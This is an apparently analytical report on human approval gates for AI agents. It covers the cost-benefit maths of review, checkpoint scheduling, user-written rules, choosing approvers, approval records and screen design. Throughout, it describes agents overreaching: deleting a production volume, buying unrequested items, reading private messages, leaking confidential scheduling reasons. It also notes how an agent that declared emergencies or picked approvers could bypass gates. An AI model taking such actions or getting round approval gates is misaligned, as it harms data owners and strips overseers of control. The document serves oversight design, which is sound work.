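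Simpler methods did worse than the language model. Across all 120 tools in the evaluation, the language model identified the full set of action labels for 72.5%, while matching on words such as "delete" did so for only 43.3%. Word matching identified the main action for 78.3%.

Yan then simulated a user who sets a "never" rule for each category of action. The classifier's errors let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped and blocked 4% of the tools outside the category. Referring low-confidence cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, so few of the classifier's errors were referred to the user. When Yan ran the classifier ten times on ten deliberately difficult tools, five received different action labels across runs.

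A classifier with a miss rate of 11% to 14% is acceptable for suggesting defaults, but not as the only safeguard for a production database. An organisation can let a classifier sort the many minor tools and have a person write the rules for the few that delete production data, move money or change access. Agents that write their own programs need a further check, because one program can call several tools. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the generated code for sensitive tools, such as those that write to a database, and pauses for approval before the code runs.

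### When does a gate pay for itself?

The criteria identify actions that could do serious harm, but approval has costs of its own. Let *p* again be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, *L* the loss if it runs, and *d* the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer refuses. Without a gate the expected loss is *pL*. A gate prevents a share *d* of that loss, so it pays when

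*p* × *d* × *L* > *R* + *W*

where *R* is the cost of review and delay for each action, and *W* is the expected cost of wrongful refusals.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a production volume. The chance of harm is 0.1%, the loss would be $500,000 and a review costs $70. The expected loss is then $500 for each deletion. Leaving wrongful refusals aside, the result depends on the reviewer:

| Catch rate | Expected saving | Cost of review | Net result |
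|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | $68 | $70 | −$2 |
| 75.8% | $379 | $70 | +$309 |

Paid testers who saw ordinary permission prompts in an Anthropic experiment had the lower catch rate, and participants who used a prompt that Hossain and colleagues designed to explain an action's consequences had the higher one. The break-even catch rate is 14%. A company whose gate fails the test can therefore remove it or give the reviewer better information, which here is worth $311 per deletion.

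Wrongful refusals can reverse the result. If the reviewer refuses a share *w* of harmless actions and each such refusal costs *F*, wrongful refusals cost an average of *W* = (1 − *p*) × *w* × *F* per action. With the prompt that produced the 75.8% catch rate, participants refused 17 of 120 harmless requests, or about 14%. At that rate, the gate in the example loses money once a wrongful refusal costs more than about $2,200. Postponing a clean-up costs far less, but missing a contractual payment deadline may cost more. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, so participants may have refused more readily than people would at work.

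*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a related formula for the share of actions that an agent should take without review. If errors do not spread from one action to the next, the formula implies reviewing every action when the expected harm exceeds the review cost, and none otherwise. By that rule, the $500 deletion always merits a $70 review. But the formula counts no remaining harm from reviewed actions, so it in effect assumes a catch rate of 100%. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the review costs more than the harm it prevents.

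If errors do spread, it may be best to review only some actions. In the worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, people review about a fifth of an agent's actions when the expected harm per action is a third of the review cost. The formula treats all actions alike, so it can't be used to select which ones to review. An organisation would choose those with the largest *pL*.

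Whether an action needs approval also depends on the other precautions available. *CASEL* (2026) estimates an action's expected harm as the probability of failure times its consequence, then chooses between six responses: run the action, verify it, try it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify, request approval, or abstain. Each response has a cost and leaves some chance of failure. In the storage example, the agent could copy the volume before deleting it. If restoring the copy would limit the loss to $2,000, the expected loss would fall from $500 to $2, and a $70 review would cost more than it could save.

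### When *p* and *L* are guesses

For rare disasters, nobody knows *p* or *L* well. To test its automated reviewer, Anthropic could assemble only 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, which employees had denied or someone had flagged afterwards. These examples show what overreach looks like but not how often it occurs. In a later analysis, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Those sessions came from a pool that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, so this figure can't be used to estimate *p* either.

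A company's own record grows too slowly to show that *p* is low. If an agent has completed *n* deletions without harm, a standard statistical rule puts the 95% upper limit on *p* at about 3/*n*. Showing that *p* is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless deletions. A company that makes ten a month would need 25 years, during which the model behind its agent would change many times. An attacker who gains influence over the agent can also raise *p* suddenly, which is why *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats exposure to adversaries as a separate criterion.

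Estimates of *L* are no more certain. Even after the deletion, PocketOS could not tell at first how large its loss was, and harm to customers may never appear in a company's accounts.

Uncertainties in *p* and *L* multiply. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1% and *L* anywhere from $50,000 to $5 million, the expected loss is between $5 and $50,000. It is often more useful to calculate the value of *p* at which the gate breaks even. With a loss of $500,000, a review cost of $70 and a catch rate of 75.8%, the gate saves money on average if more than about one deletion in 5,400 is harmful. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the threshold is about one in 970. An engineer who cannot estimate *p* might still be confident that it is above or below one of these thresholds.

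Another weakness of expected value is that it can be the same for a tiny chance of ruin and a larger chance of a modest loss. A 5% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $5 million both have an expected loss of $50. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore lets an agent proceed only if the expected loss is low enough and the probability of a large loss is below a fixed ceiling. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses a similar ceiling for severe losses. If a company capped the chance of losing more than $1 million at one in a million, the agent could not take the $5 million risk on its own.

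But checking such a ceiling requires an estimate of *p*, and one in a million is even harder to verify than one in a thousand. Where an action could bankrupt the company or seriously harm outsiders, it is safer to require approval based on *L* alone. If the likely catch rate is low, the company should also reduce *L* or forbid the action, since a gate with a 13.6% catch rate lets most disasters through.

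### Checkpoints for work that can be redone

An agent can also waste hours without doing lasting damage, because an early mistake may spoil every later step. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) model when an agent should pause a long task so that its user can check the work, in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people supervise agents. The participants typically checked the result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the error. They then told the agent how to correct it, and the agent redid the work from that point.

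The model looks for the schedule of checks that minimises the total time. Let *V*(*i*) be the expected remaining time when the user has verified everything up to step *i* of a task with *N* steps. If the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time is:

```
T(i, j) =  time to check the work at step j
         + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × V(j)
         + sum, for each step m from i+1 to j, of
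             P(first error is at step m)
             × [ time to find the error + time to explain the correction
                 + time to redo steps m to j + V(m−1) ]

V(i) = the smallest T(i, j) over all later steps j
V(N) = 0
```

An algorithm starts at the end of the task, where a check is required, and works backwards to find the best place for the next check after each step.

In the five-step example by Zhou and colleagues, the agent completes the steps correctly with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Making a check, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The calculation omits the time to explain a correction, which does not affect the schedule. Once the user has verified step 3, two steps remain. Checking after each of them takes 3.1 units on average, while a single check after step 5 takes 2.4, so the extra check takes more time than it saves.

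The published schedule places checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. The printed formula agrees that the next check after step 3 should come after step 5. But after the check at step 2, the formula gives a shorter expected time if the next check comes after step 5 (3.2 units) than if it comes after step 3 (3.7), so the published schedule may depend on a detail that the formula omits.

Zhou and colleagues tested the approach with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had between 8 and 16 steps. Each participant tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The schedule cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred it. Almost all of the benefit came from early errors, for which the schedule saved about 29% of the time. It saved about 2% for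 errors in the middle of a task and added 4.5% for late ones. The participants did not try checking after every step, so the experiment shows an advantage only over checking at the end.

The model suits work that the agent can redo, such as drafting a report or editing a copy of an image. It does not settle where to put approval gates for irreversible writes, because each check comes after the steps have run. The term *V*(*m* − 1) represents a return to the point just before the error, which may be impossible after a payment has gone out or a storage provider has destroyed a volume.

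The model also measures only time, so a mistaken deletion counts only as the seconds needed to repeat the step. More reliable agents get fewer checks. In one simulation, an agent that got 99% of its steps right needed only one check, at the end of a 16-step task. If step 4 were a deletion that could cost $500,000, a 1% error rate would mean an expected loss of $5,000, and the check would come twelve steps after the deletion, too late to prevent it.

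Finally, Zhou and colleagues assume in their model that a user who checks the work will find any error. In the preliminary study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge the problem of irreversible actions and suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes ones, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. An organisation can combine the two approaches by placing a fixed gate before each irreversible write and using the model to schedule checks on the work in between.

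### Rules that users write themselves

Users could also sort actions in advance by writing standing rules. Yan compared this with two alternatives in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other 7 went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

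One group of participants approved or refused every action. In the second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
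|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time, because participants had to write the rules first.

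Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision until the agent asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. Participants approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they were prompted about, compared with 40.3% in the group that had to approve everything. The reason for this difference is unclear from the study, partly because the rules group received prompts only for categories marked "ask". Still, the higher approval rate is evidence against the idea that people will refuse more overreach simply because they receive fewer prompts.

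Broad categories made firm rules difficult to write. "Spend money" covered both an airport ride that the user had requested and a lounge pass that the user had not, and participants' "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. Even in the private-information category, where both actions were overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked nothing necessary, only 10 of the 35 participants chose one. Participants were also prompted about 56 cases of overreach that they had said before the simulation the agent should never commit, and they approved 24 of them.

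The stakes were low and imaginary, so an administrator facing a prompt about a production database may behave differently. The groups were also not fully randomised, because Yan recruited extra participants only for the rules group. In the original randomised sample, the gap between rules and approval of every action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points.

Yan suggests narrower rules, such as rules for each recipient. Repeated approvals for one recipient could become an "allow" rule for that recipient, while new recipients would still require approval. A company can write such rules once for all its agents. It might allow payments below $200 to suppliers it has paid before, up to a daily total; require approval for new suppliers; and forbid agents to change a supplier's bank details.

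## Who should approve, and what should be recorded?

A rule that requires approval for an action also has to name the approver. A suitable approver knows the system the action would affect, has the authority to refuse, has time to review the request, and did not give the agent its task. Few people meet all four requirements for every action, so an organisation has to choose an approver for each kind of action.

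### Choosing the approver

Four people could plausibly decide whether the storage agent may delete the volume it believes to be unused.

| | Knowledge | Authority to refuse | Time to look | Independence from the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's user | Knows the purpose of the task, but perhaps nothing about the disk | Can stop the task, but may have no rights over the data | Usually present, and keen to finish | None |
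| Owner of the volume | Knows what the data is for | Full authority over the volume | May take hours or days to answer | Usually independent |
| Duty engineer | Knows how the systems work, but not why finance needs the disk | Only what the company grants | On call at all hours, but may be busy with a fault | Independent unless the engineer set the task |
| Manager | Knows the budget and priorities, but few details | Broad | Often little | Weak if the manager ordered the savings |

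The data's owner is usually the best person to approve a deletion. Someone in the finance team can remember that the disk is used once a quarter, while an engineer reading access records would see only that nobody had used it for sixty days. The user can confirm that the deletion fits the task, but this doesn't establish that the company can do without the data. Surapani and colleagues point out that users may ask for things that their organisation prohibits, and that an organisation may connect an agent to tools that a particular user has no right to use. In both cases, the user's approval doesn't authorise the action.

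The right approver depends on the action. A duty engineer can judge better than a data owner whether restarting a server will interrupt service to customers. A manager can approve spending above a team's budget or settle a dispute between two owners. The user is often the right person to approve an email sent in their name, because only they know what they want to say.

The approver should be independent of the person who requested the action. Someone who has asked an agent to cut the storage bill already expects to find waste, and may accept weak evidence that a disk is unused. A dishonest employee could also use an agent to do something the company would never let that employee do alone. Separation of duties guards against this only if the approver can refuse without repercussions, which is doubtful when the request comes from the approver's boss.

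The gate needs a reliable way to find the right approver. Companies commonly label each disk, database and account with an owner's name, but these labels go out of date when people change jobs. If the label is missing or names someone who has left, the gate should send the request to a fixed fallback, such as the head of infrastructure, not to the agent's user. The agent must not be able to edit the labels or choose among approvers, because it could then send a request to whoever is most likely to agree.

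Sometimes the owner works for another organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. A manager can approve changes to their own company's records but not to a supplier's. Under shared rules, the two companies can agree in advance who approves changes on each side. On the open internet there may be nobody to ask, and the company can only decide what its own agent may send or accept.

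In a small startup, one person may be the user, the owner, the on-call engineer and the manager. That person's approval can still catch a mistake, but it isn't an independent check. A backup or a delay before deletion would probably protect the company better than a second approval from the same person.

### Delegation, absence and escalation

Before going on holiday, an owner should name a deputy, state which actions the deputy may approve, and set an end date. Surapani and colleagues describe well-formed delegation between people and agents as a chain in which authority can shrink at each step but never grow. The same principle works for deputies. If the finance team's data owner may approve deletions of finance volumes, the deputy may get the same power or less, and should not pass it on.

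A deputy also has to know enough to decide. Owners tend to pick whoever is available, and an engineer standing in for the finance team may have the authority to approve a request without knowing the quarterly accounts. The gate should also check that the deputy isn't the person who set the agent's task. Otherwise, that person could approve the agent's request while the owner is away.

If an approver doesn't answer, the gate can escalate the request to someone else. For the storage volume, the owner might have a day to respond and the deputy another day before the request goes to the owner's manager. The manager has more authority than either but probably knows less about the disk, so the manager can often help most by finding someone who knows. If the manager doesn't answer, the request expires and the volume is kept.

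A refusal should stay on the request's record throughout this process. Suppose the owner refuses the deletion and the agent proposes it again the next day, when the deputy is on duty. If the screen does not show the earlier refusal and the reason for it, the deputy may approve a deletion that a better-informed colleague has just rejected.

### The emergency override

An emergency override lets a duty engineer act without the owner's approval, for example when a server is leaking customer data and its owner is asleep. Many hospitals have a similar arrangement for patient records, called "breaking the glass". A doctor can open a normally restricted record by giving a reason, and the hospital reviews the access afterwards.

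Only a person should be able to invoke the override. An agent that could declare an emergency would have a way around every gate, and so would an attacker who controlled it. The engineer should sign in personally, name the emergency and release one specific action. The override should lapse after that action or after a short time. It should alert the owner immediately, since the owner may wake up and know of a better remedy.

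A company can exclude permanent deletion from the override, because very few emergencies require it. Erasing the leaking server, for instance, would also destroy the evidence and perhaps the only copy of the data.

Someone other than the engineer should review each use of the override within a few days. The reviewer should ask whether the danger was real, whether a smaller step would have been enough, and why no regular approver could answer in time. The review must judge the engineer by what they knew at the time, or engineers will hesitate to use the override when they should. If engineers use it every week, it is no longer for emergencies, and the company probably needs more approvers or a different rule.

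### Three approvals at Citibank

Organisations often add a second or third approver to their riskiest actions. Citibank had three approvers when it mistakenly sent nearly $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon on 11 August 2020. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in Manhattan, described what happened in a ruling in February 2021.

Citibank administered a large loan to Revlon and meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders. Because some lenders were leaving the loan at the same time, staff entered the transaction in the bank's loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, intending to divert the principal (the sum originally lent) to an internal account. This required an account number in three fields, but the outside contractor's employee who entered the payment filled in only the one labelled "principal".

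A second employee of the contractor checked the entry, and a senior manager at Citibank gave the final approval. All three believed that the one field was enough. The request for final approval included a note that the principal was going to the internal account, and the manager repeated this when replying. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount, and the staff expected the interest to leave anyway. The bank then sent out about $894 million of its own money as principal and noticed the mistake the next day.

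Some lenders returned the money and others refused. Furman ruled that those who refused could keep the $504 million at issue, but an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Citigroup Wins Appeal in $500 Million Revlon Transfer Case* (2022).

The procedure gave some protection against fraud, because no one employee could send the money alone, but it did not protect against all three drawing the same wrong conclusion from the same field. A reviewer could have caught the error without understanding the fields by comparing the total about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million due.

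### Does a second approver help?

The effect of a second check depends on what the second person catches among the errors that the first has missed. If the first approver catches a share *a* of harmful actions, and the second catches a share *b* of those that remain, then

combined catch rate = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*

At Citibank, *b* was zero for this error. Hospitals provide better data on how large *b* usually is, because many require two nurses to verify a drug and its dose before a patient receives it.

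Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking*, compared the two methods with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Pairs of nurses prepared medicines in two-hour simulations that contained planted errors. Each nurse did both single checks and independent double checks. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. Double-checking added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

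If the second nurse had been as likely to catch a missed error as any other, the pair would have caught 88.6% of errors. The observed rate implies that the second check caught only about a third of the errors a single nurse missed. Some errors are hard for everyone to spot, so two people tend to miss the same ones. People also make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In the trial, nurses with under five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

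The benefit also depended on experience. Among nurses with five years or more, double-checking raised detection from 63.2% to 82.5%. Among less experienced nurses, detection fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Westbrook (2026) writes in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article for hospital staff, that nurses working in pairs were 10% less likely to detect errors. That figure appears to describe each nurse's individual performance, since the pairs together caught more.

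Earlier studies were weaker. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant association, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. An older review, *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012), also found too little evidence to support or refute the practice.

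Two of the trials in the later review show why the evidence is hard to interpret. A 1992 trial on three hospital wards covered 129,234 doses and found 2.12 errors per 1,000 with two nurses and 2.98 with one, but it relied partly on voluntary reports, which miss many errors. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) describes a simulation in which 43 pairs of nurses were given a wrong dose and a wrong drug to detect. Double-checking pairs caught the wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% for single checks, and the wrong drug 100% of the time, compared with 54%. However, the two groups handled different drugs, and the double-checking group had insulin, which nurses may handle more carefully.

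Results from ordinary hospital wards are less encouraging. In a study Westbrook describes, observers watched nurses give more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required independent checks for nearly 70% of the doses, but only about 1% of those checks were independent. In 93%, the nurses shared information while checking, and errors were no less common than with a single check. Errors were less common when nurses chose a second check that the hospital did not require, perhaps because they asked for help when they were unsure. An approver should likewise be able to ask a colleague for a second check when no rule requires one.

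The dispute is about how widely to require double-checking. Westbrook wants hospitals to stop mandating it and let nurses judge when they need a second person. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), in *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, defends a small number of well-chosen checks. It cites studies in which independent checks found up to 95% of errors, enough to reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. At the 77.7% detection rate in the 2026 trial, the same error rate would fall only to about 2.2%, compared with 3.4% after a single check. ISMP's case for selective checking is sound, but 95% is a best case and a poor basis for planning. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year British research programme that includes a controlled trial of single-checking and may provide better evidence from working hospitals.

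These results transfer only roughly to AI agents, because a nurse checks a familiar procedure and an approver may face a new kind of action each time. They still allow a rough estimate of whether a second reviewer is worth the money. In the earlier example, deleting a production volume had an expected loss of $500 and a review cost $70. If a second reviewer raised the catch rate by 11.4 percentage points, the gap in the trial, the expected loss would fall by $57 per deletion, which is less than the review costs. A gain of 19.3 points, as among the experienced nurses, would reduce it by about $97, which is more than the review costs.

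Requiring a second approver also blocks more harmless actions. If either person can block an action, and each wrongly refuses 14% of harmless requests independently of the other, together they refuse about 26%.

### When is a second check independent?

A second check is independent if the second person can reach a different answer from the first through their own reasoning. Hospital researchers call a check "primed" if one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by naming the dose before the other has read the label. Koyama and colleagues report that in the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, independent checks caught both planted errors more often than primed checks did. They also describe junior nurses who did not correct a senior colleague's mistake, and suggest that just knowing whose work it is may bias the checker.

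Suppose an agent asks two engineers to approve deleting the storage volume because no server has used it for sixty days. Both check this claim against the same access log and approve. The second engineer has only repeated the first one's check, and both have missed that the quarterly accounts need the volume. If one engineer checks the log and someone in finance checks the team's calendar, the two approvals rest on different evidence. The gate should hide each person's decision from the other until both have answered, and a refusal by either should stop the deletion.

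The type of question an approver answers also matters. Pfeiffer (2020) distinguishes comparing prepared drugs with a prescription, which takes attention, from judging whether the prescription is right, which takes thought. Software can compare a volume's identifier with the saved request far more reliably than a tired engineer can, so a company that pays for a second person should have that person judge whether anyone will need the data.

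Even a well-designed second check may be skipped or rushed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or shortened checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague. Some also thought the risk was too low to justify checking. These are mostly staffing and layout problems, which reminders alone are unlikely to fix. If an organisation requires two approvals for every routine deletion, both people will probably approve without careful review, so it makes more sense to require a second approver only for a few actions where someone with different knowledge could change the decision.

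### What the approval record should contain

Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and remain open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably meet all three requirements. An approval record supplies much of the evidence needed to check them. The invented example below shows a complete record for the storage volume.

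| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Delete volume 7F3A in the production account, with no backup first; fingerprint of the saved call attached | Did the action that ran match the one the approver released? |
| What the approver was shown | Saved copy of the screen: owner "finance", 800 GB, last access 8 January 2026, agent's note "unused for 60 days" | Could the approver have known that someone needed the disk? |
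| Who asked | Storage agent, version 12, on Tom Reyes's task "reduce the storage bill" | Whose task led to the deletion, and which software proposed it? |
| Who decided | Priya Nair, infrastructure lead, signed in with a personal security key; approved | Who can explain the decision? |
| Authority | Deputy for Helen Marsh, finance data owner, 2–20 March; may approve deletions of finance volumes | Did Nair have the right to approve this, and who gave it to her? |
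| Times | 9 March: request 10:02, opened 14:31, approved 14:33, ran 14:34; approval valid for 24 hours | How long did Nair look, and was the approval still valid? |
| Reason | "No recent use, fits the clean-up task" | What did she rely on? |
| Later change | None to the call; volume at version 41 when requested and again just before the run | Did anything change between the request and the deletion? |
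| Result | Provider confirmed deletion; recovery possible until 11 March, 14:34. Added 7 April: finance reports accounts missing | What happened, and could anyone still have reversed it? |

In April, when the finance team looks for its accounts, the company can use this record to investigate fairly precisely what went wrong. Nair saw that the volume belonged to finance and was last used on 8 January, just after the end of a quarter. This was a clue that finance might still need it, but she spent two minutes on the request and did not ask the team. If the screen had shown only the agent's note, she would have been much less likely to notice the clue, and the company would need to look first at the screen's design. The authority field points to a further cause. Marsh had given her power of approval to an engineer who did not know how finance used the disk. The record can help the company decide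 how to divide the blame between them, but it cannot settle the question.

A log entry that reads "approved by user" doesn't identify the user, the arguments of the call or what was on the screen. It also doesn't show whether the user had any authority over the finance team's data. With only that entry, investigators could not tell a careless approval from a reasonable one based on bad information.

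A shared account causes a similar problem even when the rest of the record is complete. If six engineers sign in as "ops-admin", the company knows that one of them approved the deletion but not which one to ask about it. It also can't verify that the approval was independent, because the same engineer could have set the task and approved the deletion, or given both approvals where the rules require two. Each approver therefore needs a personal login, and a deputy needs their own instead of using the owner's.

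The gate should write the record itself, in a store that neither the agent nor the approver can alter. Corrections and later events, such as the report from finance, should appear as new entries beside the originals. The saved screen may contain salaries or customer details, so the company should restrict who can open it. The company should also keep the record long enough for problems to come to light. In the example, finance noticed the loss 29 days after the deletion, so if the company had erased its log every two weeks, the record would already have been gone.

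Even a full record shows only that someone pressed a button. Zhao and colleagues warn that a signature for a double check does not establish that two nurses thought independently. Recording how long each approval took can help a little. An approval two seconds after the request opened is good evidence that nobody read it, but two minutes could mean careful reading or an unrelated phone call.

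## What must the approver see?

Even a careful approver can allow a harmful action if the request doesn't show what the action would do. Many requests show the command that the agent proposes to run but not its effect.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead to such harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (a few had both problems). Most of the reports came from GitHub, where programmers report faults in software, so they show how review fails but not how often.

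One prompt asked the user to approve the command `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever instructions the file `setup.py` contains. Installation scripts often have this name, so the request looks routine, but the file could delete a folder or send the user's passwords to a stranger. By approving the command, the user authorises anything in the file that their account can do. A fingerprint of the saved call doesn't help, because the call is the same whatever the file contains. The gate would also have to fingerprint the script and show the approver what it does.

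A prompt can show more code without being clearer. In another example from Zhong and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent Codex asks for approval of a dense script that only replaces one word in one file. A line showing the old word and the new one would be much easier to judge.

Approvers also read selectively. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, followed by a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 32% said they checked the named file. People probably overstate how carefully they read. The title of a request should therefore name its most important effect, as in "Delete the finance team's 800 GB disk" instead of "Run storage command".

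### Four screens compared

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published the experiment that produced the 75.8% catch rate used earlier. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Each participant made 12 decisions about requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests were harmful.

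The screens contained progressively more help:

- **Short description:** a brief statement of the action, as in a conventional prompt.
- **Exact action:** the description plus the tool's exact arguments.
- **Full log:** the exact action, the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- **Consequence statement:** the same facts as the full log, arranged around a statement of what the action and the earlier steps would do together, with links to the supporting events.

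| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

With the short description, participants approved more than half of the harmful requests. On the other screens, approvals of harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points, while approvals of harmless requests fell by only 6. Participants therefore mostly became better at telling the two apart, though some of the improvement may reflect a general reluctance to approve.

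Most of the improvement came from adding information. Approvals of harmful requests fell by 22.5 percentage points when approvers saw the full log instead of the short description. A reduction of that size would save about $110 per deletion for the production volume discussed earlier, where the expected loss was $500, and would add 22 seconds of reading.

The benefit of the last step, from the full log to the consequence statement, is uncertain. Participants approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the statement. After statistical adjustment, the difference was −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to +3.8. The statement may therefore have greatly reduced harmful approvals, had no effect, or slightly increased them. The evidence that it saved time is a little stronger. Participants decided about five seconds faster with the statement than with the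 log, although the interval for that difference only narrowly excluded zero.

Only 20 people used each screen, and none of them was responsible for real data or money. Approvers at work also see far fewer harmful requests, and their attention may decline over many harmless ones. The ranking of the screens is therefore more likely to hold at a company than the percentages are.

### Harm that builds up over several steps

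An approver can recognize some bad requests from the request alone. If an agent asks to send a company's invoices to an unknown address, the approver can refuse after reading the address. In the invoice case described earlier, however, the request to email the auditor was wrong only because the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows several steps before, so even a screen showing the exact arguments would not reveal the problem.

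The full log contains the information the approver needs, but the approver has to find the step where the agent selected the raw rows and connect it to the attachment. The consequence screen shows the user's limit, "summary totals only", and shows that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows. It doesn't label the request a violation, so the approver still has to compare the attachment with the limit.

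When the harm depended on earlier steps, participants approved 22 of 80 harmful requests with the consequence statement and 29 of 80 with the log. When the problem was visible in the request itself, they approved 7 of 40 with the statement and 10 of 40 with the log. But when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either screen. These groups are small and overlap. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a one-sentence statement may be too compressed for long chains, and that a small diagram showing how each file came from the others might work better.

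Because small payments can add up, a payment request should show the running total. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that is allowed to spend up to $250 a day. If the agent asks for approval before a third $90 purchase, the request should show that the purchase would bring the day's spending to $270.

In one insurance example, a manager must review any account with more than $250,000 in losses over five years. An agent finds $210,000, so the account passes, but a late document then adds $75,000. An approval screen that still showed "loss check passed" would correctly report the earlier check but mislead the approver, because the account is now over the limit.

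Another rule sends any account with three or more material exceptions to a more senior reviewer. The software finds four, but later steps merge one, remove one as a duplicate and classify one as immaterial, which leaves one, below the threshold. Each decision may be reasonable, but nobody reviewed the three together, and the approver cannot see them in the final count. The request should list the exceptions left out of the count and the reasons for leaving them out. More generally, the gate should calculate such figures from the original records, because they can become less accurate each time a summary is summarised again.

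An approver can't detect some harms by reviewing a single request. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may disclose when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when that appointment is a confidential job interview. Both days are free in both cases, so either message looks harmless. The approver would have to compare the two cases to see that the choice of day depends on why the user is busy.

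Pandey and colleagues prove that software can't detect this kind of leak if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. A human approver who sees one message has the same problem. Before deploying the agent, an organisation can look for such leaks by running it on pairs of cases that differ only in the confidential detail.

### What to put in the request

Hossain and colleagues derive their screen from a few design rules. The request should restate the user's limits, show the exact action, state the combined consequence, link each claim to evidence, and mark missing evidence. The invented request below applies these rules to the storage volume.

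```
DELETE THE FINANCE TEAM'S 800 GB DISK?

The approver must see the exact action, the limits on the agent's task, the consequences, the evidence, and what remains unknown. They must also see whether the action can be undone and what happens if nobody answers. Suppose an agent asks to delete volume 7F3A from the production account without backing it up first. The request should include the task instruction, "Delete only disks that no team needs", with its attribution (Tom Reyes, 9 March). It should state that finance would lose all 2,140 files on the disk, including 14 named "quarterly accounts". The approver should be able to check the file list, the owner label, and the access log, which shows that the disk was last used on 8 January. They should also see that nobody has asked finance whether it still needs the files, that an administrator can undo the deletion only until 11 March, and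 that the disk will stay if nobody answers the request.

[Approve]   [Refuse this deletion]
[Refuse, and leave all finance disks alone]
```

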